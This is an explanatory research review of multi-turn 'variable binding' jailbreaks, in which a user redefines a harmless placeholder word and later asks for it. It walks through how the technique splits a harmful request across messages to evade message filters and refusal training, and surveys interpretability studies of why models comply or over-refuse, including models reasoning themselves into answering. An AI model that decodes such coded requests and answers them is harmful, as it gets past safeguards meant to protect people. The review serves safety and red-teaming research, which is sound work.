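# Variable Binding Across Conversation Turns as a Route Around Refusal Training

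## What is variable binding across conversation turns?

Variable binding means linking a word to a meaning given elsewhere in the same text, so that the word can stand for that meaning later. Lawyers do this when they define "the Supplier" on the first page of a contract and then use that term instead of the firm's name. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also follow such definitions, including ones a user gave several messages earlier.

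Variable binding is usually harmless and useful. For example, a programmer can tell an assistant that "the old server" means a certain machine, then use that phrase for the next hour. But a user can also give a harmless word a harmful meaning in one message and use only that word in a later request, so that no single message both names the harmful thing and asks for it. Security researchers class this as a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a jailbreak that needs more than one turn is called a multi-turn attack. The neutral word, pronoun or phrase that carries the hidden meaning is called the placeholder.

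### Why a definition lasts

A model's memory of a conversation is mostly the text of the conversation. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". Developers who build on Claude likewise send the full history with every request, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. Both companies can also store the history on their servers, which saves developers some work, but the model still processes the whole conversation so far plus the new message at each turn. OpenAI accordingly bills every earlier message in a stored chain as input. The text the model processes is called the context. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory", and on most of the company's current models it can be up to a million tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word.

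A definition from the first message is still in the context, word for word, at the ninth, but it can get lost as the conversation grows. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages when the context fills up, and Anthropic's "compaction" feature replaces the early parts of a long conversation with a summary, which may not preserve the definition. A new conversation starts without the definition unless the product carries notes over from earlier chats.

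In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) used harmless words to measure how much a model acts on a definition in its context. They instructed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, to read one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence, such as one about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Averaged over 870 ordered pairs built from 30 words, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word ("letter" in this example) from about 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

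The link was looser than that of a variable in a computer program, which keeps its value until an instruction changes it. After the same redefinition, one ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs, with the mouse called by its own name, was enough to switch the preferred completion back to "mouse". Goworek and Dubossarsky tested one model on single prompts, not conversations, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to a chat with a larger system. Still, a plain definition clearly has a large effect on the completion, and later text can undo that effect.

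### The safeguards

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), describes the traditional form, in which the model either complies in full or refuses outright based on the user's prompt. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a method that scores the safety of the answer instead. Both methods build the safeguard into the model, which can use the whole context.

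Developers also put separate classifiers around the model, which may have less information than the model does. A message filter judges one message in isolation, while a conversation-level monitor judges it in light of the conversation so far. The same underlying classifier can serve as either. *TRACE* (2026) describes the original release of Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, as scoring individual messages, and presents a variant that rates the latest message using the full conversation. Several deployed moderation systems now use conversation context, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes another design, the exchange classifier, which judges the model's output together with the input that produced it and can therefore catch an answer that would look benign by itself.

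Two numbers measure how well any of these works. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. A monitor that catches 90 of 100 harmful conversations and flags 50 of 10,000 harmless ones has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Both numbers can change a lot depending on whether the cases are messages or conversations. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 18% of harmless twenty-message conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰).

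### The birdhouse

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, explain the technique with an example that could not hurt anyone. The user wants an academic paper. "Build" is to mean "write", "interesting" is to mean "academic", and "birdhouse" is to mean "paper". The request then becomes a request to build an interesting birdhouse. Reduced to its essentials, and spread over four turns, it goes like this:

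| Turn | New message from the user | What a message filter has to judge | What the model can work out from the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Build" stands for "write" | A remark about two common verbs | One substitution, nothing to do yet |
| 2 | "Interesting" stands for "academic" | A remark about two adjectives | Two substitutions |
| 3 | "Birdhouse" stands for "paper" | A remark about two nouns | Three substitutions |
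| 4 | A request to build an interesting birdhouse | A request for help with woodwork | A request to write an academic paper |

Let m₁ to m₄ be the four messages, and let D be the set of substitutions that m₁, m₂ and m₃ establish. The model can act on the request D(m₄), which is the last message with the substitutions undone. A message filter receives m₄ without D, so it cannot compute D(m₄), however capable it is. A conversation-level monitor does receive D, but it must still be able to carry out the substitution.

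(The messages that Gibbs and colleagues used are less innocent in appearance than the table suggests. Their last message also instructs the model to undo the code, so a filter could at least notice that some code is in use, if not what it hides.)

Variable binding across conversation turns splits a harmful request between messages. One message names the harmful topic but contains no request, and another contains the request for help but doesn't name the topic. A safeguard that looks for both in the same message will find each separately but never together.

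The stronger claim, often made, that no single message is objectionable holds only if it is acceptable to mention a dangerous thing without asking for anything. An explicit definition includes the original word next to its substitute. In the birdhouse case that word is "paper", but in a harmful case it would be a word that a crude keyword filter could spot at once.

A filter usually has to allow mentions of dangerous things, because nurses, teachers, novelists and police officers mention them routinely. For their control tests, Gibbs and colleagues wrote 1,200 prompts that contain toxic words but have a benign purpose, such as a question about the best ways to prevent domestic abuse, and 1,200 with no toxic words. A filter that blocked every mention would stop many explicit variable definitions, but it would also produce false positives, such as blocking the question about abuse prevention.

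### Three ways to bind a word

An explicit definition, such as using "birdhouse" to mean "paper", is the easiest form to study because the experimenter knows exactly which word stands for what. It is also rather conspicuous, because people don't often redefine words this way.

Pronouns and descriptions that refer to something earlier in a conversation also bind variables, but without an explicit definition. If someone has been discussing a sourdough starter and asks how to keep it alive during a two-week holiday, "it" is bound to the starter. Linguists call this coreference, meaning that two expressions refer to the same thing. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CoSafe*, used coreference to build a safety test of 1,400 dialogues in 14 categories of harm. In each dialogue, an earlier message names something and the final question refers back to it by a description or a pronoun. Nearly every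 real conversation contains this kind of reference, so a defender can't usefully treat the form itself as suspicious and has to work out what the expression refers to.

In the remaining form, nobody states the link or refers back to an earlier mention of the thing. The meaning comes from repeated use. Suppose a user tells a few stories in which "the lamp" purrs, chases string and sleeps on the radiator, and then asks what to feed the lamp. A human reader would understand that "the lamp" means a cat. The word "cat" has not appeared, so the condition about mentioning the thing does not apply.

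It is less settled whether models can learn a binding from use than from an explicit definition. Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, showed models long sequences of familiar words whose order followed a random walk over a hidden grid. As the sequences grew, the models' internal representations of the words rearranged themselves, rather suddenly, to match the grid instead of the words' usual meanings. Enough context can therefore shift what a word stands for inside a model, but using the shifted meaning is harder. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that open models often failed to apply meanings they had demonstrably encoded, and that even the strongest closed reasoning models they tested were unreliable with new patterns. The amount of context also seems to matter.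 When Goworek and Dubossarsky gave their model a single sentence that used one word in place of another, with no instruction, the completions barely changed. However, Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, report that repeated use can attach a harmful meaning to a harmless word and get a request past refusal training. Together, the four results show at most that binding by use works sometimes and depends heavily on the task and the amount of context.

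### Decomposition and escalation

People often group variable binding with two other techniques that also spread harm over several messages. The distinction matters because the defenses differ.

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into parts that each look acceptable and combines the answers, which can be done on paper after the chat has ended. Similarly, someone planning a surprise party could ask for a cake recipe in one conversation, a playlist in another and the wording of an invitation in a third, without having to tell any model that there is a party. Variable binding requires the model itself to work out the meaning of the request, so the definition must be in its context. If the user sends the last message of the birdhouse example in a new conversation, the definition is missing and the model gives plans for a nest box.

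A monitor that receives the same conversation as the model has access, in principle, to everything the model uses to recover the hidden request. With decomposition, by contrast, the incriminating combination may exist only in the attacker's notes.

Terms in the literature do not follow this distinction neatly. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs, et al., 2025) uses "payload splitting" for attacks that break harmful content into benign components, which the target model then recomposes, and it includes multi-turn jailbreaks in this category. Under the definition used here, such attacks count as binding because the target model does the recomposing.

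Gradual escalation works differently. The user opens with harmless requests and makes each one slightly more harmful than the last. The best-known example is Crescendo, a method from Microsoft researchers, which Gibbs and colleagues describe as steering a conversation from benign prompts toward harmful topics. The words keep their ordinary meanings while the request itself changes. By the end, the latest message may be objectionable on its face, in which case a message filter has a fair chance of catching it. Escalation is also hard to study in a controlled way, because it can't fit in one message and still be gradual. With a coded request, an experimenter can split a single prompt containing the definitions and the request into several messages, then compare the results of the two versions with the content held fixed.

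Nothing stops an attacker from mixing the three.

### From string variables to dialogues

Early versions fit into one message. In 2023 Kang and colleagues split the text of a request into pieces, assigned each piece to a variable, and had the model join them. The variables held fragments of the original wording, not new meanings. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), the report on a large prompt-hacking competition, credits them with the example and calls the method payload splitting. That July, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) listed it in *Jailbroken* among many ways of disguising a request that a model can still follow. Word substitution came in February 2024, when Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, replaced words in a request with unrelated ones and supplied the key in the same prompt. The four models in the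 paper's later version decoded between 82% and 98% of these requests, far more reliably than they decoded most of the letter-scrambling ciphers tested. By mid-2024 the idea had moved into dialogue, with Yu and colleagues using back-references in June and Gibbs and colleagues using word substitutions across multiple turns.

### What counts as a success

All of these studies report how often an attack works. Most call this figure the attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts counted as successful, but they count successes quite differently. Handa and colleagues had a second language model label each reply safe or unsafe and divided the number of unsafe replies by the total. Gibbs and colleagues labeled replies by hand and left out the ambiguous ones. Broomfield and colleagues used StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores a reply from 0 to 1 according to how far it engages with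 the harmful request, and counted any score above zero, in any run, as a success. Under that rule, a model whose replies all score 0.2 has an attack success rate of 100%, whereas averaging the scores would give 20%.

The figure in Yu and colleagues is the proportional drop in a harmlessness score when a question moves from a single prompt into a dialogue, not a share of attempts. This is how Llama 3 could have an attack success rate of 30.5% even though a separate classifier found fewer harmful replies in the dialogues than in the single prompts. Rates from these papers cannot be compared without checking what each paper counted.

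## Why might a model answer a coded request that it would refuse in plain words?

A model answers a coded request when it works out what the placeholder means, but that meaning doesn't trigger the refusal it was trained to give. Researchers understand fairly well how models work out the meaning, at least in simple cases, but they know much less about why the refusal fails. Most of the evidence on both comes from small open models, because the experiments need access to a model's internals.

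### How a model links a word to its meaning

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which encode what the model has computed about it so far. Attention lets each token draw on the activations of the tokens before it. Training fixes the model's weights before a conversation begins, so a link that a user makes up during the conversation can only exist in the activations.

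Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models link people to places in short texts. In one example, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to keep track of which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it does this with internal tags called binding IDs. Alice and France would share one tag, and Bob and Thailand another. When the question mentions Bob, the model would look for the country with Bob's tag.

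They write the activations of the k-th person e and the k-th country a as sums:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms represent the word itself. The b terms are the tag, which depends only on the pair's number, not on the words in it.

If this account is right, changing one piece should leave the rest intact. Feng and Steinhardt first tested factorizability, the prediction that each word's activations hold everything the model uses about that word. They ran LLaMA 30B on a second text with different people and countries, then copied one country's activations into the first run. If Italy's activations replace France's, for example, the model should place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. The results followed this pattern. They then tested position independence by altering the position information the model receives so that the two people, or the two countries,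 effectively traded places. The answers barely changed, so the model wasn't just matching words by position.

Feng and Steinhardt also switched the tags themselves. They used many texts to estimate the difference between the first and second tags, then added it to one word's activations and subtracted it from the other's. The table shows how often the model's answer still matched the text.

| Tags switched between | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
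|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The two countries | 0% | 3% |
| The two people | 0% | 1% |
| Both the countries and the people | 97% | 99% |

Switching one set of tags broke almost every link, and switching both sets restored them, as expected if the model matches people to countries by tag. Using random vectors instead of the tag difference left accuracy at 97% or above. Every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families showed the same mechanism, but Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that models solved differently.

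Since the tag doesn't depend on the words, the mechanism that links Alice to France could just as easily link "birdhouse" to "paper", or a harmless word to a harmful one. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used facts about people, not redefined words.

Later work complicated the picture. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used texts that list the contents of seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B they found a direction along which the boxes lined up in order of mention. They call a box's place in this line its ordering ID. When they pushed the activations of Box Z one step along the direction, the model tended to answer that the box contained the stone, and after two steps, the map. (Sometimes an answer repeated or the model skipped one.)

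Order seems to matter here, while Feng and Steinhardt found that position didn't. The two results are compatible because adding filler words at the start of the text changes every box's position but not which box comes first. Dai and colleagues built data sets with filler text to separate order from position, and conclude that the direction encodes order.

Both studies used short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, went up to 20 groups of linked words and found three ways of retrieving an answer, which models use together. Take the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie":

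- The positional mechanism notes that the question concerns the second clause and looks there.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. Asked what Ann loves, the model looks for the word that it stored together with "Ann".
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer straight to the answer. The model needs it for a question like "Who loves pie?", because it processes text from left to right and had not yet reached "pie" when it processed "Ann".

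Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine language models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of those models on all ten tasks. The positional mechanism dominated only near the beginning and end of a list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the model's behavior, and many of the remaining answers came from clauses next to the right one. The other two mechanisms compensated for much of this weakness. A simple model combining all three had 95% agreement with the language models' next-word probabilities.

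For a short code like the three birdhouse substitutions, retrieval should therefore be easy. A long codebook would probably cause more mix-ups among the middle entries, but not a collapse in accuracy. The model also needs many layers to compute what a placeholder means, whereas the meaning of an ordinary word is largely there from the start. In the smallest model that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, the information needed to find the answer gathered at the last token only in layers 16 to 18.

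### Mismatched generalization

A model may understand a coded request but fail to refuse it. The best-known explanation is what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very wide range of material, including codes, translations and eccentric definitions. Safety training covers a much narrower range, largely requests in plain words, so an input can fall outside that range and still be easy for the model to understand.

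Their account concerns behavior, but *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a similar split inside OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer publishes snapshots from each stage of training. The study compared internal directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining and had a cosine of 0.76 with the version after safety training. The direction behind refusal had a cosine of only 0.16 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model. In this model, at least, the ability to tell right from wrong and the tendency to refuse came from different stages of training.

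In one model, moral judgments and refusals relied on different information. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping only the moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgments but 24% of the effect on refusal. With so few pairs, the confidence interval for a closely related difference included zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, moral content drove refusals about as strongly as judgments. A narrow basis for refusal may therefore explain failures in some models, but not every model has one.

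An unfamiliar format does not always lead to compliance. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same requests in plain text and with letters replaced by look-alike characters. They also included harmless requests on matching topics, which most studies of encoded prompts leave out. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. With the look-alike letters, it refused 99% of both, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Anyone who tested only harmful requests would have wrongly concluded that the encoding made the model safer. Qwen2.5-7B kept more of the distinction, refusing 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones.

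On two of the four models, the loss came from the surrounding text, which announced an encoding, and not from the altered letters. This may help explain why word substitution works differently. A request to build an interesting birdhouse is ordinary English, and if the substitute word was defined several turns earlier, the request contains nothing odd to set off a refusal. Zhang and colleagues didn't test word substitution, so this explanation remains a guess.

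### Structural safety

"Improve the generalization of safety training" is a vague goal. Broomfield and colleagues turned part of it into a condition that an experimenter can check. Let M be a set of linked pairs (x, y), in which x and y mean the same thing and are equally harmful but differ in form. For example, x might be a request in English and y its Welsh translation, or x a single message and y the same text over several turns. A system is "M-link safe" if, for every pair in M,

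a safe response to x guarantees a safe response to y.

A defense solves structural safety for a class of these links, such as all translations, if it makes the system M-link safe for every M in the class. In the birdhouse case, x is the plain request for an academic paper and y is the coded one. If the topic were harmful and the model refused x, it would also have to respond safely to y.

This condition is narrower than mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues' examples include requests for material from a website that appeared in pretraining but that safety training never mentioned. Broomfield and colleagues exclude such cases because the problem is the content of the request, not its form. The narrower condition is useful in practice because the plain version of a request serves as a control for the coded version. It also suggests rewriting unusual inputs in plain English before the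 model evaluates them, as a defense.

The first of two remaining difficulties is deciding what counts as the same meaning. Broomfield and colleagues accept either a clearly specified transformation that reasonably preserves meaning or a high similarity between embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text. Coded requests fit the first test better than the second, because the embedding of a sentence about birdhouses may be far from that of a sentence about papers, even with the definitions attached.

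The other difficulty is that the condition doesn't measure usefulness. A model that refuses every request satisfies it perfectly, and so does a model that never gives a safe response. Zhang and colleagues' result for Llama-3.1-8B shows that the first case is a real possibility. Any test of structural safety therefore needs harmless pairs too.

### Reading a word's meaning layer by layer

Mismatched generalization describes the failure but doesn't identify where in the model it occurs. Yona and colleagues tried to find out by studying cases where repeated use had given a harmless substitute word a harmful meaning. They used two tools to track the word's meaning at each layer of a model.

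The logit lens is the simpler method. A model normally converts activations into a prediction about words only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that conversion to activations from an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. The method is quick, but its results are noisy because training doesn't prepare the earlier layers for this conversion. The conversion is also built to predict the next word, which is not quite the same as the meaning of the current one.

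Patchscopes uses the model to interpret its own activations. The researcher copies the activations for one word into an unrelated prompt, whose pattern leads the model to repeat the word in a certain position. The model's output indicates how it interprets those activations. Patchscopes should return "lamp" for the early-layer activations of the word "lamp" in a text about a lamp that purrs and sleeps on the radiator, and "cat" for the later-layer ones if the binding has worked.

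Yona and colleagues applied Patchscopes to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and averaged the results over 29 requests. In the early layers, the substituted word decoded to its ordinary meaning. The probability of that meaning then fell, and the probability of the harmful meaning rose in the later layers. At layer 12, the ordinary meaning was still more probable.

They singled out layer 12 because of earlier work on refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding one direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless instructions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, steering with this direction works best at layer 12. The word's meaning thus seemed to change after the layer where refusal was easiest to influence.

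A single example from the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, read with the logit lens, looked similar. The harmful word appeared at the placeholder only from about layer 55, while the words after the placeholder kept their usual readings. It also appeared earlier, around layer 40, at the article just before the placeholder, but that reading may just reflect a prediction of the next word.

These results are correlational. Yona and colleagues chose all 29 requests because the model had already failed to refuse them, so the average has no comparison group. Coded requests that the model refused might show the same late change of meaning, in which case the lateness would not explain why it answered the others. One causal test would be to move the change to an earlier layer, or block it, and check whether refusals return.

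### Too early or too weak?

Yona and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that refusal depends mostly on the early layers, and the harmful meaning appears only after the model has decided whether to refuse. They compare this to a type of software bug in which a program checks a file, but someone changes it before the program uses it.

The layer-12 result doesn't establish this, because steering at layer 12 affects every later layer and could still strongly change a decision that forms at layer 20. Yona and colleagues also took their measurements at the substituted word, whereas other studies find the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. At each layer, the last token can attend to what the earlier tokens hold at that depth. In the later layers, the last token therefore has access to the harmful meaning, so the explanation works only if refusal no longer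 uses that meaning.

Some evidence for this comes from a close relative of the same model. Reblitz-Richardson compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones in Llama-3.1-8B and replaced the activations of one with those of the other at different layers. Swapping in the harmless version consistently reduced the refusal signal below layer 15, but no longer did at layer 16. In OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding swap still worked at the layer where those models read the request. Llama's refusals thus seem to be determined about halfway through the network, which would fit the first explanation, although the experiment did not test coded requests.

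A model may answer a coded request because the harmful meaning emerges after the model has checked for harm, even if the refusal forms later. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in one multilingual model, harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart at layer 9, while the change in activations that accompanies a refusal was still growing at layer 18. (Activations tend to grow with depth anyway, so the size of the change is weak evidence of when it matters.) If the refusal depends on harm that the model detects around layer 9, a coded meaning that emerges at layer 15 is too late to trigger it. Nobody has measured the timing of both harm detection and the change of meaning on the same coded requests.

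Yona and colleagues' other explanation is that the word's representation mixes its original and harmful meanings. It may contain enough of the harmful meaning to shape the answer but not enough to trigger a refusal. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's work, models also adopted harmless redefinitions only partially.

Yona and colleagues found that the larger Gemma 3 models refused more often when given more context establishing the new meaning, which favors the mixture explanation. If the problem were that the harmful meaning arrived too late, more context should help only if it also made the meaning change at an earlier layer, and the Gemma results don't show whether it does. A more direct explanation is that added context increases the harmful part of the mixture until it is large enough to trigger a refusal.

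Unless someone measures the threshold independently, the threshold idea can explain almost any result, since every successful attack counts as a signal below the threshold and every refusal as a signal above it. Both explanations could also be true at once if the signal is too weak at the time of the check and grows stronger afterwards.

### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Both explanations rest on the doubtful assumption that the model would refuse if it represented the request as harmful in time and strongly enough. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes formatting markers that follow the instruction. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model gave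 the wrong response, while those at the end of the input grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. They took a harmless instruction, added a question about whether it could cause harm, and shifted the model's activations along each direction. Shifting them along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly". The answer generally stayed "No" when they used the refusal direction, even though that direction can make a model refuse harmless instructions. They also found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, so the model complied even though it still represented the request as harmful.

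Reblitz-Richardson found the same separation in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, where the two directions had a cosine of 0.16. The steering result has held up less well. Pushing along the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that compared it with random pushes of the same size. The two signals are clearly separate when researchers read them, but whether the harmfulness direction controls the model's judgment seems to depend on the model.

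A model might answer a coded request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or it might represent the harm and answer anyway. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) varied harm and alarming vocabulary independently and found that refusal depended more on harm than on vocabulary, which doesn't fit the theory that models refuse only in reaction to alarming words. But a harmful request without alarming words still uses other words in their usual senses. A coded request also changes what words mean, so it is a harder test than Kwon's.

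*HARC* (2026) reports that different jailbreaks disrupt different steps in a model's refusal process. A role-play attack called DAN suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, lowered the harmfulness signal. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, suppressed both signals, and the model's internal representations of its prompts were similar to those of harmless ones. For DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly after the model had started its answer, too late to stop it.

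Word substitution resembles CodeAttack more than DAN, since it hides what the request is about rather than trying to persuade the model to comply. It probably works mostly by preventing the model from recognizing the harm. Kwon's observation that rewritten and encoded prompts degrade the harm signal is consistent with this. If so, monitors that read activations may also miss the harm, because they can only detect a signal that is present.

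### Does reasoning before answering close the gap?

Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers right away. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, which could undo the timing problem. Once a model has written that "birdhouse" means "paper" and that the user therefore wants a paper, the plain request is in the context as text, and the model processes it from the first layer up. If refusal normally comes too early to catch a coded meaning, the model should now be able to refuse. Evidence from one small model that doesn't reason first doesn't show whether a reasoning model would.

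Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They gave 15 models harmful requests either in full or in fragments that the model had to combine, with a neutral question at the end. The fragmented task differs from word substitution, but both require the model to work out the request. An automated judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted every answer below 5 as safe, even if it gave partial help. In short contexts, the models gave safe answers to 100% of the requests that stated the harm and 55% of those that left it to be inferred. In the longest contexts, of 64,000 tokens, the figures were 95% and 42%.

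Failure to combine the fragments can't explain the gap, because it would have produced safe answers. A control with harmless requests confirmed that the models could combine fragments. GPT-OSS-20B worked out 95% to 100% of the fragmented harmless requests at every context length. With harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell as low as 40%.

More reasoning considerably increased the share of safe answers. In the longest contexts, the larger GPT-OSS-120B answered 12% of the inferred requests safely at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. In short contexts, the corresponding rates were 72%, 91% and 92%, so raising the effort from medium to high made almost no difference.

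Fu and colleagues also classified the written reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, using contexts of 16,000 tokens. At low reasoning effort, 73% of responses combined the fragments without recognizing the result as harmful, and another 20% included a warning but complied. At high effort, these shares fell to 13% and 10%. This supports the guess that models answer hidden requests mainly because they don't recognize the harm, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused an answer.

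Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, reached a more skeptical conclusion. They trained a linear probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to predict from the first token of the reasoning whether a model would eventually refuse. Across four open reasoning models, its accuracy was 76% to 88%, with refusals and compliances weighted equally. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. The reasoning sometimes appeared to switch between refusing and complying, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the final response. Turning reasoning on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and where it did change outcomes, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

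The two studies share one model, GPT-OSS-20B, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The difference in tasks probably matters more. Ri and colleagues used standard sets of harmful and harmless prompts, in which the model can mostly tell what the user wants by the end of the prompt, so further reasoning adds little. When the model has to work out the request, reasoning can supply the missing information. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and Ri and colleagues note that they didn't cover conversations with several turns.

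Reblitz-Richardson's experiments with GPT-OSS-20B show that reasoning can at least change the outcome. When the model's reasoning began with an analysis that made a harmless request look harmful, the model refused all 7 requests tested. When the analysis excused a harmful request, the model complied with 6 of 10, and with 5 of the same 10 in a repeat. The samples are tiny, and the experimenter supplied the opening text, so the results don't show how often a model's own reasoning changes its decision.

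Working out a hidden request gives a model another opportunity to refuse, but the same reasoning can also lead it to comply. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that recognize a request as harmful and then reason their way to answering it. In Fu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 had the best overall record on requests that the model had to infer. It still answered only 67% to 92% of them safely, depending on the structure and the length of the context, while it answered all of the requests that stated the harm outright safely.

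## Does spreading the same request over several turns change the result?

Spreading a request over several turns changes which attempts succeed, but controlled tests don't show that it reliably raises the share that succeed. Many papers report much larger advantages for multi-turn attacks, but most of their comparisons also change the wording, the attacker or the number of tries, so the extra turns may not be the cause of the advantage.

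### The same code in one message or several

Gibbs and colleagues tested each coded request both as a single prompt and as the same text split across several messages, to isolate the effect of the turns. They used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. All eight date from the first half of 2024, so the exact rates are now of historical interest. The main tests left out uncoded requests because they had almost never worked in early trials.

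They labeled 382 cases by hand. A reply counted as a success if it was a clear attempt to answer the harmful question, even if the answer wasn't dangerous. On average, 21.0% of the single prompts and 24.1% of the multi-turn versions succeeded. With so few cases, the three-point gap could be due to chance.

The user's words were the same in both versions, but in the split version the model replied to every message, so by the last turn the context also contained its replies to the definitions.

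### Prompting structure asymmetry

Two formats can have the same success rate and still succeed on different requests. Gibbs and colleagues therefore counted the attacks that worked in one format but failed in the other. Let S be the number that worked only as a single prompt, M the number that worked only over several turns, and B the number that worked both ways. The prompting structure asymmetry is

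(S + M) / (S + M + B),

or the share of successful attacks that depended on the format.

For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of successful attacks worked only over several turns, so a developer who tested only single prompts would have missed them. Another 8.3% worked only as a single prompt, which means 50% of successful attacks worked in just one of the two formats. The direction reversed for GPT-3.5, where 33.3% of successful attacks worked only as a single prompt and none worked only over several turns.

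These figures are hard to interpret because each prompt ran only once in each format, and a model's answers vary from run to run. If every attack had a 50% chance of working in each format, then on average 25% would work in both, 50% in only one, and 25% in neither. Two-thirds of the attacks that worked at least once would seem to depend on the format, even though the format made no difference. An asymmetry of 50% is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a structural effect.

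The tilt toward one format is more informative, since chance alone would favor neither, but the counts are small. The 382 cases were split among eight models, about 48 each, and most attacks failed. The percentages for Opus fit 5 and 1 out of 12 successful attacks, or 10 and 2 out of 24. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time, and at least as uneven as 10 to 2 about 4% of the time. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that random variation could change the size of the effect, but consider it unlikely to explain all of it, because several models tilted clearly in one direction or the other.

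### Comprehension as a limit

A coded request works only if the model decodes it, and six of the eight models decoded fewer requests when the text was split across several turns. GPT-3.5 decoded 25.0% of the single prompts and 16.7% of the multi-turn versions, while Claude 3 Opus decoded 93.5% and 87.1%.

Among the attempts that the model understood, 28.7% of the single prompts and 36.1% of the multi-turn versions succeeded, widening the gap from three points to seven. When a model understood both versions of an attack but only one succeeded, it was nearly always the multi-turn version. Gibbs and colleagues infer that splitting a request makes it harder to defend against but also harder to understand, and that the two effects partly cancel out in the overall average. If so, stronger models would be more vulnerable to split requests because they decode them more reliably, unless their safety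 training also improved.

The labeling rules weaken this inference. A refusal counted as understanding, so a model that refused because the format looked suspicious would be scored as understanding a request it never decoded. Some of the high comprehension scores may partly reflect frequent refusals.

Much of the wider gap also came from prompts that asked the model to write its answer in a simple letter cipher. Among understood attempts, these prompts succeeded 38.6% of the time in one message and 54.1% when split over several. Prompts that asked for an ordinary answer, as the birdhouse example does, succeeded 22.9% and 26.7% of the time, so splitting them added only about four points.

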